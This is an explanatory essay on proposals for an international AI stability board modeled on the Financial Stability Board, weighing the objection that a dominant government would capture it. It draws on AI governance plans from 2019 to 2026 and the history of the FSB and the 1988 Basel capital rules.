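# Would an international AI stability board hand power to the government that dominates it?

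## What an AI stability board would be, and who has proposed one

An AI stability board is a proposed international body that would assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and coordinate the national authorities that regulate it, but would have no power to punish anyone. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which was created in 2009 by the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The FSB monitors the financial system and makes recommendations that have no legal force. Since 2019, various authors, companies and governments have proposed similar bodies for digital technology or for AI. "AI stability board" is a general label for these proposals, which go by different names.

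Several of the proposals date from 2026 and concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known developers of these models are American companies, and some of the 2026 proposals would put the United States in the lead. One objection is that the strongest government would come to dominate the board, with the most influence over what it examines, concludes and publishes, and would gain influence over everyone else through it. The usual reply is that the board would only publish, while regulators would keep the power to act. One such regulator is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Whether that reply works depends partly on the board's powers, which differ considerably between proposals.

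### Findings, standards and enforcement authority

A finding is a published judgement of fact or risk. For example, a testing laboratory might publish a finding that a small part of a toy comes off when pulled. In AI, a finding might be that a certain model has a dangerous capability.

A standard is a written rule or test method that others may adopt. For the toy, it sets how hard the laboratory must pull and how small a part must be to count as a choking hazard. For AI, it might describe how to test a model for the dangerous capability before release.

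Enforcement authority is the legal power to demand information, order changes, block a product or impose a fine. The laboratory has no such power, but the government inspector can order shops to take the toy off their shelves. A careful shopkeeper may remove the toy when the laboratory publishes its findings, before any inspector orders it, so a body that only publishes can still do good or harm. An AI stability board would issue findings and standards, and governments would keep enforcement authority.

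### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB replaced a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. In February 1999 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, seven rich democracies, endorsed a plan for the forum by Hans Tietmeyer, then head of Germany's central bank. It brought together treasuries, central banks, supervisors and international financial institutions, and first met in Washington that April, according to the FSB's own history. After the crisis of 2007 and 2008 spread quickly into emerging countries, the forum no longer suited the job, mainly because it did not represent the world's regions, according to the Banque de France. In November 2008 the G20 leaders asked it to take in more members, and at their London summit in April 2009 they decided to replace it with the FSB. A forum that started with the G7 thus had to admit more members within ten years, which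 is a precedent for anyone designing a similar body for AI.

The FSB has been an association under the Swiss Civil Code since January 2013, the same legal form that Swiss clubs and charities use, and has its seat in Basel. Its current articles of association (FSB, 2025) list as members the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of 24 countries and territories, along with two European Union institutions. The other members are four international financial institutions, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and six bodies that write standards or bring supervisors and central bankers together. China and Russia are members. The United States takes part through its Treasury, Federal Reserve Board and Securities and Exchange Commission.

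All FSB members sit in the Plenary, its only decision-making body. The Plenary decides by consensus, which means a proposal passes if nobody objects after a proper chance to do so. Any member may leave at any time. The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel institution that serves central banks, funds the FSB under a renewable agreement, and members can add voluntary contributions. Larger economies and financial centres get more seats in the Plenary. Extra seats don't bring extra votes under a consensus rule, but these formal rules don't determine who has the most influence in practice.

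The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) sets out the FSB's tasks. The FSB assesses weaknesses in the global financial system and identifies what regulators should do about them. It passes information among authorities, advises on market developments, coordinates the bodies that write financial standards and supports planning for cross-border crises, particularly at firms whose failure would endanger the whole system. It can develop its own standards in areas that no other body covers. It also checks whether members keep their commitments.

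The committee on vulnerabilities looks for weaknesses. If it finds a material one, the committee on regulatory cooperation analyses it further or drafts a response. The Plenary adopts the resulting report, standard or recommendation, and the committee on standards implementation then tracks how members act on it.

The FSB produces documents, some giving general guidance and others reviewing a single country. In 2026 it published for consultation 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, covering internal governance, the control of risks at each stage of a system's development and use, and cyber and supplier risks (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*). Members also agree to periodic peer reviews, in which the FSB examines how well a country is meeting its commitments and publishes the result. In November 2025 it reported on Spain's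 efforts to protect its financial sector against cyberattacks and other operational failures (FSB, 2025). It recommended, among other things, that the Spanish authorities draw up a comprehensive picture of the threats and set up a single national channel for reporting incidents.

Under Article 10 of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) articles of association, its policy decisions are not binding, and members can opt out of any activity that conflicts with their own law or policy. Spain, for example, is free to ignore the FSB's decisions. The FSB's charter creates no legal rights or obligations (Article 23), and the FSB describes itself as working by "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members commit to implementing international financial standards, and the FSB reports periodically on how far they have done so.

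The FSB issues findings and standards but has no authority to enforce them. Its members come from central banks and supervisors with legal power over the banks in their own countries, so they can turn its recommendations into rules at home. An AI board on the same pattern would need members with similar legal power over AI developers, and AI regulators are much newer than bank supervisors.

### Plans from 2019 to 2023

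The first proposal modeled on the FSB covered digital technology in general. Robert Fay, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a Digital Stability Board in 2019. The idea returned in T20 Italy's *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (2021); the T20 is a network of think tanks that advises the G20. The brief compares digital technologies with the global banks and insurers that expanded from the 1990s under light and ineffective regulation, until the financial crisis. The G20 responded to that crisis by creating the FSB, and the brief argues that the G20 should now lead in the same way. Fay and Medhora, both of CIGI, considered the G20 the obvious body to set up the new board, and likened the task to the Bretton Woods agreement, which shaped the financial order after the Second World War. The G20 would lead as a group.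 Countries outside it would have no part in founding the board, which is a smaller version of the weakness that made the G7's forum fail.

In August 2023, *The AI power paradox* (Suleyman and Bremmer, 2023) applied the model to AI. Mustafa Suleyman then led the company Inflection AI, and Ian Bremmer had founded the political consultancy Eurasia Group. They proposed three institutions. A scientific panel, like the one that assesses climate research for governments, would establish the facts about AI. The United States and China would work towards guardrails against an arms race, with a third party to police them. A Geotechnology Stability Board would handle dangerous disruptions. It would pool expertise, work with national regulators to prevent or respond to AI crises, and deal directly with the large technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks that are too important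 to fail.

Their plan goes well beyond the FSB by giving the board enforcement authority. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open-source model, they wrote, the board must have "the clear authority" to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. They also wanted leaving the system to be "costly enough to deter noncompliance", whereas an FSB member can leave at any time. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page summary from the same month, does not include a takedown power. Its board would assess vulnerabilities and coordinate the response, which is close to the FSB's own mandate.

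The plan therefore has a strong and a mild form, and only the mild form is strictly an AI stability board. In the strong form, the board could give orders to national regulators, so the fact that they would keep the power to enforce is no defense of it. Bremmer and Suleyman did not name a leading country. They wanted all major AI powers to take part alongside technology companies, with a final veto over policy decisions reserved for states.

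The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, made a more detailed proposal in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a memo from about 2023. It proposes a forum under the G20 that would work by "soft law", with members agreeing on compatible standards and rules that domestic regulators would then put into practice independently. SCSP ruled out a treaty organisation with binding rules because treaties are hard to ratify and many people distrust international institutions. Peer reviews would put political pressure on members, as in the FSB. A country that fell short would also look riskier to investors, who might withhold or withdraw their money.

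SCSP wanted to include China, partly because it thought common rules would work better if they covered more of the world economy. Its other reason, openly about American advantage, was that membership would make China less likely to gather other countries around rules hostile to "U.S. values and interests", even if the forum deadlocked. Only G20 members and states home to a generative-AI developer above a certain threshold of computing power would qualify. SCSP gave the United Arab Emirates as an example of the latter.

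The voting rules are unusual. Companies above the threshold would be full members with votes. States would together hold two-thirds of the voting weight and companies one-third. Within the states' share, each state would have one vote for each qualifying company based there, with a minimum of one. Suppose 20 states join, along with 12 companies with equal votes, eight based in country A and four in country B. Country A would have eight of the 30 state votes, country B four, and the other 18 states one each. A's government would then hold about 18 per cent of the total voting weight (8/30 × 2/3), and the eight companies based there another 22 per cent (8/12 × 1/3). A state without a company would hold about 2 per cent.

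In this example, one country's government and companies together have 40 per cent of the vote. They might not vote the same way, and SCSP did not specify what majority a decision would require. But the formula gives the most weight to whichever country has the most AI companies. That country would also pay the most, because national contributions to the budget would follow voting shares. The FSB decides by consensus, which at least gives every member the same formal power to object.

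### The plans of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and that would include China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the proposal, based on a Bloomberg report. The body would reportedly develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policies for high-risk uses. It could also keep Washington and Beijing talking when relations were bad. None of these reported tasks would give it enforcement authority. Membership would centre on "leading governments", so the role of smaller countries was unclear.

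Five weeks later, on 17 June, the leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, had a long lunch with the heads of several AI companies. They discussed an international forum, potentially under American leadership, that would set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed the idea and spoke first among the executives. The leaders of France, Germany and the United Kingdom attended, as did Donald Trump and his secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury.

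Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries". That seems to exclude China, which OpenAI's plan in May had included. Lehane also hoped common standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Access was a widespread concern because the US government had shut off foreign access to two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic the week before.

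At the same lunch, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly likened the proposed forum to the FSB, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. But the remark reached the press through an official at OpenAI, which was promoting the forum. The press coverage does not show how far Carney meant the comparison to go, including whether it extended to the FSB's consensus rule and its Chinese and Russian members.

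Altman set out the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. As quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a "US-led" forum with three tasks. It would set common standards, have experts give an "impartial" assessment of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and open up the technology to countries and firms that join and keep to its rules. Participants would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman also wanted the forum to act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and to guard against the commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely.

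The standards and the analysis match what the FSB does, but the last function has no counterpart there. The FSB cannot cut a country off from banking for ignoring a peer review, whereas Altman's forum would offer frontier models to those who follow its rules and, by implication, withhold them from those who do not. This is conditional access, which means making frontier models or chips available only to countries or firms that follow agreed rules. Losing access might hurt a country that depends on American models more than a fine would, even if the forum had no legal power over it.

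Altman argued in the same article that no single country should be left to dominate the technology, which is in tension with a forum led by one country. The word "impartial" also leaves open who would choose the experts. His examples suggest different kinds of institution. He cited international financial standards, which fit the FSB model, but also aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

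SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because companies train frontier models in data centres where outsiders can see very little. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the companies' offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

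In September, OpenAI said it was meanwhile working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea of Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, according to the AFP report in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. That model starts from an industry policing itself within one country, whereas an AI stability board would follow the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which governments share information across borders.

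A proposal without an American leader followed a week later. On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A 21st country had joined by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

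*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a body that would "verify compliance", but the statement promises only to enable verification. That could mean inspections by the institution itself or agreed methods for national authorities to use. Either would provide something the FSB's peer reviews do not. The statement gives the institution no power to fine a company or withdraw a model.

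By design, no country would lead this institution, and any UN member could help to shape it. But as Stanciuc noted, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the statement's signatories on 22 September. The statement remained open for endorsement, so these governments had not necessarily refused. Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group that created the FSB. Without the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries under their jurisdiction, an institution of this kind would have to assess frontier models largely from the outside.

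Two more calls followed in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November, described the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had also called for a global AI watchdog in July 2023. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

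## The objection and the reply, set out as arguments

The objection to an AI stability board is that the strongest government would dominate it and use it to influence everyone else. Several steps in this argument are unstated, and someone can accept most of them and still favour a board.

### The objection

1. A few governments control most of what a board would depend on, such as frontier models, chips, test results, expert staff and money.
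2. Such governments can steer an international body whatever its voting rules.
3. The board's findings and standards change what other states and firms do.
4. So the dominant government gains influence over other states and firms through the board.
5. That government ends up with more influence than it would have had without a board.

All five premises are needed to reach the conclusion that creating the board hands power to the government that dominates it. If premise 1 were false, and thirty countries each had their own frontier developers, chips and testing laboratories, the board could do without any one country, and no government could dominate it. The real world is far from that. GeekWire (2026) reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, sees an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes, mostly American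 ones.

Premise 1 is about a few governments, but the conclusion is about one. If the United States and China both sat on the board, each might stop the other from controlling it. The objection is therefore stronger against the forum of democracies that OpenAI described in June 2026 than against OpenAI's May 2026 plan, which included China.

Without premise 2, a fair voting rule would be enough protection. Under the FSB's consensus rule, any member can block a report, Spain as much as the United States. According to the objection, this equality is only formal, because a strong government also has informal influence, which comes from money, staff, information or the threat to leave rather than from any voting rule.

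The first two premises matter only if premise 3 is true. If nobody acted on the board's findings, a government would gain nothing even by writing them all itself.

Step 4 can fail even when the first three premises hold, because a government that openly slants a board's findings may destroy the trust that led other countries to act on them. The argument therefore needs premise 3 to be true of slanted findings as well as honest ones. That is more likely when the slant is hard to see, for example when a government influences which models the board examines but does not alter the results.

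Premise 5 compares a government's influence with a board to its influence without one. Suppose the United States could get 20 countries to adopt its testing rules by bargaining with each of them over chips. If a board raised that number to 30, it would increase American influence. But if membership forced American officials to defend their rules in front of rivals, and only 15 countries adopted them, the board would reduce American influence even though the United States still dominated it. A government can have a great deal of influence without a board, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

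### The reply

The usual reply has three premises and a conclusion:

- (a) Power over others requires enforcement authority.
- (b) The board has no enforcement authority.
- (c) National and regional regulators can reject its findings.
- (d) So capturing the board yields little.

If (a) and (b) are true, the board has no power of its own for anyone to capture. Even without legal force, it could exercise power through regulators if their own law obliged them to follow its findings, but premise (c) rules that out.

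The reply doesn't dispute premises 1 and 2, or the comparison in premise 5. Its defenders can accept that Washington would choose the staff and edit the reports, and still maintain that little would follow from this.

Premise (b) is true of an AI stability board by definition, but not of every plan that resembles one. Suleyman and Bremmer wanted a board that could order the removal of a dangerous model. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, wants a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Altman's forum is harder to classify, because conditional access could hurt a country without any legal order.

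Gill gave a version of the reply in September 2025, the week the United States attacked the UN's role in AI. He said that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions", as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. This covers (b) and (c), since it is about where legal power lies, but it doesn't establish (a), the claim that influence is harmless without legal power. SCSP's plan for a forum on AI risk also left regulation to domestic authorities, yet SCSP expected the forum's peer reviews to frighten investors away from countries that fell short. A body that can do that has some power over countries even without enforcement authority, so SCSP's reasoning counts against (a).

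Something close to (a) came up in a debate about a different kind of overseer. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an internal risk team's and the freedom to publish their findings with limited redactions. He cited bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, was unconvinced, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which drew on a CNBC report. Government examiners in a large bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report, and Hill said it was unclear what they would do there without such powers.

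Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for the main developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto. But he said they can document risks that a developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release. Hill and Ziegler were talking about companies, and a state may be harder to influence. Still, Ziegler's experience is limited evidence that findings can affect decisions without legal force, as premise 3 requires.

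### Where the two arguments meet

The arguments collide at premise 3, that the board's output changes what others do, and at premises (a) and (c) of the reply.

Premises 3 and (a) rest on different ideas of power. In the objection, a government has power over others if it can change what they do. In the reply, it has power only if someone can compel them by law. Choosing the narrower meaning doesn't settle the dispute, because a country that gives up a useful model over a slanted finding loses the model either way. Defenders of the reply could better argue that people who act on a true finding are using information and submitting to nobody. That works for honest findings, but the objection is about slanted ones, which lead people to choose based on false or incomplete information.

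The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* accepts (b) but still rejects the reassurance. It answers a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for a global non-profit agency whose tasks would include helping to fight misinformation. The commentary grants that governments, not the agency, would impose any penalties. But it argues that a king, president or prime minister who wanted to silence someone could point to the agency as an outside authority, and its findings would make the punishment easier to defend. This argument supports premise 3, but it shows that any ruler who finds the agency useful could benefit, not that one dominant government would.

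Governments can also attach their own penalties to a text that has none. In November 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, an AI security text signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He was speaking by video message to a summit in Barbados, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If governments treated a board's standards in the same way, a company that ignored them would lose customers. Premise (b) would still be true of the board, but it would do little to protect the company.

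The dispute over (c) is about what "can" means. No law stops a regulator from rejecting a finding, but its ability to do so in practice depends on having the staff, computing power and access to check the finding itself. The EU AI Office has legal powers to obtain information from developers, but many countries have nothing similar. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). According to GeekWire, researchers and developers across all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train AI models, for work on local-language data. A regulator that lacks these resources could legally reject a finding but would struggle to say what was wrong with it.

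Firms complicate (c) further because they can act on the board's findings without waiting for a regulator. If the board announces that a model helps criminals break into banks, a bank may drop the model the same afternoon. A regulator is still free to reject the finding, but if it does so six weeks later, the developer will already have lost that customer.

### Four fears that are easy to confuse

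Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI could tip the balance of power towards "a few companies, countries, or individuals", according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). It makes sense to group the three in a general warning about AI, but they are separate problems when designing a board, and the objection is only about a country gaining power.

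Suppose a board publishes a finding that a Chilean company's model can help criminals break into bank computers. Banks in a dozen countries stop using the model within a week, though nobody has ordered them to. Four people might each object to this for a different reason.

| Fear | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Domination by one state | The US government supplied the testers and kept the board from examining an American model with the same fault. |
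| Too much power in the board itself | No government interfered. The board's staff used a poor test, the finding is wrong, and the Chilean company has nowhere to appeal. |
| Capture by companies | Three large developers wrote the test method around their own products, which pass it easily. |
| Exclusion of poorer states | The finding is correct, but the board tested the model only in English. Kenya had no seat from which to ask for tests in Swahili, and nobody noticed that the model is more dangerous in that language. |

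The last case is more plausible than it may seem. According to allAfrica's report on the Barbados summit, models perform far worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them.

Changing the board to address one fear can make another worse. If no government could dismiss the board's staff, the US government would find it harder to protect the American model, but the Chilean company would have even less recourse against a mistaken test. Giving companies seats would bring in technical knowledge that many governments lack, but it would also let developers shape the tests. A seat for Kenya would help Kenyans, but if Kenya's government relied on American models and chips, it might be reluctant to vote against the US.

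### Who holds which fear

Critics expect the US government to dominate a board, but that government says it fears the international body would have too much power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). A month later the American delegation to the UN's disarmament committee called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025).

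Kratsios gave the fullest version in his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for centralisation and raises the danger of "tyrannical control". He also said that focusing on speculative risks entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries. The speech therefore touches on three of the four fears, but not on domination by a single state.

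Kratsios also described international efforts on AI as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". That description excludes what an AI stability board is meant to be, a body with no legal force but some effect on what countries do. If he were right that a body without binding powers is only symbolic, premise 3 would be false and the domination objection would fail.

American officials kept to this position as the proposals for a US-led forum appeared. On 25 June 2026, eight days after Altman pitched his forum to the G7 leaders, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework for governing AI and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 21 September the United States did not join the 20-country call for control of frontier models (Hallas,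 *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

These statements don't show that the United States would refuse to lead a body of its own design. The administration might not regard a forum run from Washington as a globalist scheme, and it wants American rules to spread. Its executive order on AI exports is meant to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration is pursuing that aim without a board, which is a reason to take the comparison in premise 5 seriously.

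Chinese officials have mostly expressed their view by favoring the UN as the venue. In September 2025 the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu backed a central role for the UN, NBC News reported, and a year later China was still not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In the UN, unlike in a forum of democracies, China has a seat and the United States can't decide who joins. That preference fits the fear of domination by one state, but it is weak evidence that Chinese officials object to domination as such, because the UN also suits China's interests by giving it a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council.

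The main concern leaders of smaller states have raised is exclusion. Mottley said at a summit in Barbados that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that apply to them. Guterres said at the same summit that 111 of the countries that took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never before joined any discussion on AI.

Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, Mottley said it should, and that the switch had to be a condition of the sale. She also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants at the summit proposed regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Measures like these would make premise (c)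 more likely to hold, because a country that can run its own tests is better able to reject someone else's.

All of this is consistent with supporting an international body. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore signed the September call for governments to explore one. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland also calls for countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Unlike domination, which can be a reason to have no board, exclusion is a reason to have a board with more members and better-equipped ones.

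Jordan Ryan made the case against a closed group in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), published four days before the Évian lunch. Ryan was replying to an essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan's first complaint was about verification. The group would be able to see clearly what its friends were doing, but some of the danger lay elsewhere, and a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people in member and non-member countries alike. The second complaint was that the group would lack legitimacy. Countries that had no part in writing the rules would have little reason to follow them, and Amodei's essay mentioned developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to share.

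This combines an objection to domination by a group of states with an objection to exclusion. It differs from the five-premise argument in what it assumes about excluded countries. Ryan expected them to withhold their cooperation, which would make a closed forum ineffective, while the domination objection assumes that they would go along with it. Both can be right about different countries, since one that depends on American models may comply while a rival with its own developers does not. Ryan's remedy was a body with broad membership and the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The reply could not be used to defend such a body, because it would have enforcement authority. It is also close to what the US government says it fears.

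The fear of capture by companies has grown as developers have proposed overseers for themselves. The Straits Times (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body in September 2026. That month, according to 凤凰网, critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety concerns to promote rules that might shield them from competition and liability. Hill argued that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which a company can set up without government help.

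Guterres believes that power is moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". If so, they could capture a board even if no government dominated it. The leading American developers and the American government don't always want the same thing, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed, and a rule that limited the government's influence over a board might not limit the companies' influence.

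## How a government can dominate a body it does not formally control

Premise 2 of the objection is that a strong government can steer an international body whatever its voting rules. Political scientists have studied such bodies, some of them decades old, through archives, staff interviews and counts of decisions. Their evidence points to five channels of influence.

1. Choice of members: a government can influence who takes part, or move the real negotiation to a smaller group.
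2. Agenda and chair: whoever chairs a body or drafts its papers has a large say in which questions it takes up.
3. Money and staff: a body may hesitate to offend a government that pays much of its budget or lends it experts.
4. Removal of officials: a government can campaign to have a director dismissed or replaced, and the next director will remember it.
5. The threat to leave: a body that loses its strongest member loses money, information and relevance, so the other members may give way before anyone walks out.

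### Who holds what in the Financial Stability Board

Larger economies get more seats in the FSB's Plenary, but no country has more than three. The accounts that the FSB (2026) published in September list 57 national representatives. Eleven countries have three each, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil and Italy. Another eleven have two each, and Hong Kong and Singapore have one each. The United States has the same number of seats as Italy, although its economy is more than ten times as large. Five EU countries together have 13 seats, not counting those held by the EU's own institutions.

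The membership has become slightly more balanced over time. Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey each had one authority listed in the FSB's *Financial Stability Board Charter* (2009), and each now has two. Russia still formally has three representatives, but its authorities "have agreed not to participate" in meetings at present. This informal understanding kept Russia out of meetings without a formal expulsion, which could have been difficult because the Plenary decides on membership by consensus.

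About 70 other jurisdictions have no seat but belong to six regional groups, where they can comment on the FSB's work. The charter also gives these groups the job of promoting international financial policies in their regions. Kenya's central bank, for example, can comment on a standard but not block it, and the FSB will then encourage Kenya to apply it. Members of the public can respond to consultations, but the FSB held only one in the year to March 2026 and received nine responses.

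Five people have chaired the FSB:

| Chair | Post held at the time | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Mario Draghi | Governor, Bank of Italy | 2009–2011 |
| Mark Carney | Governor, Bank of Canada, then Bank of England | 2011–2018 |
| Randal Quarles | Vice chair for supervision, US Federal Reserve | 2018–2021 |
| Klaas Knot | President, Dutch central bank | 2021–2025 |
| Andrew Bailey | Governor, Bank of England | since 2025 |

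An American has chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for about three of its 17 years, and nobody from Asia, Africa or Latin America has held the post. Two years after the FSB began work, Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* found no set rules for how members pick the chair, and attributed this partly to the informal habits of central bankers. The charter specifies only that the Plenary appoints one of its own representatives for a three-year term, renewable once. Chairs may keep their national jobs, but they must serve only the FSB and its members when acting as chair.

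The choice of chair matters because, under the FSB's charter, the chair nominates the secretary general, the heads and members of the standing committees, and the members of the Steering Committee, which prepares the options that the Plenary decides on. The Plenary can reject the nominees, but accepting a list of names is easier than agreeing on a new one. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* lists a Canadian as the current head of the committee on vulnerabilities, an American for regulatory cooperation, a Japanese official for implementation and a Swiss official for the budget.

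The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel provided 14.9 million of the Financial Stability Board's 15.2 million Swiss francs in funding in the year to March 2026, about 98 per cent, as well as free offices. The IMF and Hong Kong's monetary authority provided the rest. The US Treasury therefore has no contribution to withhold. A government that wanted to cut off the FSB's funding would have to persuade the central banks that run the BIS. The current funding agreement lasts until January 2028 and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice.

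The secretariat has up to 40 staff, of whom 72 per cent come from Europe, 14 per cent from the Americas and 14 per cent from Asia. Most are on secondment from member authorities. The charter bars them from taking instructions from home, but someone who expects to return to the Bank of France or the Federal Reserve may not want to annoy it. A staff of 40 also can't examine the world's financial system alone, so it probably relies most on the members with the largest research departments, including the American authorities.

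None of this looks like American domination. Europe has more seats and staff than its economic weight would suggest, every chair has come from one of the richest countries, and the consensus rule lets any member block a decision. But consensus can also hide influence, because officials who know that Washington will object to a report may never draft it, and no minutes will record an objection. It is impossible to tell from seat counts how often that happens. The process is easier to see in the history of another committee in Basel, because people involved later described it to researchers.

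### The 1988 Basel rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together bank supervisors, who came from 12 countries in the 1980s. Like the FSB, it issues standards without legal force. Its best-known early standard, from 1988, set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is roughly the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors lose anything. The standard required capital equal to 8 per cent of the bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. A $100 million loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so the bank needed $8 million in capital. The same loan to the government of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a weight of zero, so the bank needed no capital for it.

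The push for these rules came from American domestic politics. According to Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest US commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil a total of 140 per cent of the banks' own capital, and the three countries then couldn't service the loans. The US planned for the IMF to lend the countries the money. Congress agreed to contribute $8.4 billion but demanded stricter capital rules for American banks in return. The banks complained that this would help their foreign competitors, especially the Japanese, so Congress directed the Federal Reserve to seek an international standard.

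Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, took the idea to the Basel Committee in March 1984. An insider quoted in *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) said the other members greeted it "with a yawn". The United States could not simply direct the committee to adopt it.

Instead the Americans bypassed the Basel Committee. During 1986 they negotiated quietly with the Bank of England, which already used a similar system and supervised the European financial centre with the most American banks. On 8 January 1987 the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve published a joint plan, *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), and expressed the hope that other countries would follow. There was also a threat, not always subtle by Blom's account, that banks from countries with different rules might lose access to New York and London, the two leading financial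 centres. That same month the Basel Committee decided to negotiate an accord of its own.

American and British officials then put pressure on Japan, whose finance ministry did not think Japanese banks needed more capital. The officials made pointed statements, and several Japanese banks' applications for US licences stalled. Japan joined the talks. Its banks owned shares that had risen enormously in value, and Japan wanted 70 per cent of these paper gains to count as capital. The three countries settled on 45 per cent and reached agreement in September 1987.

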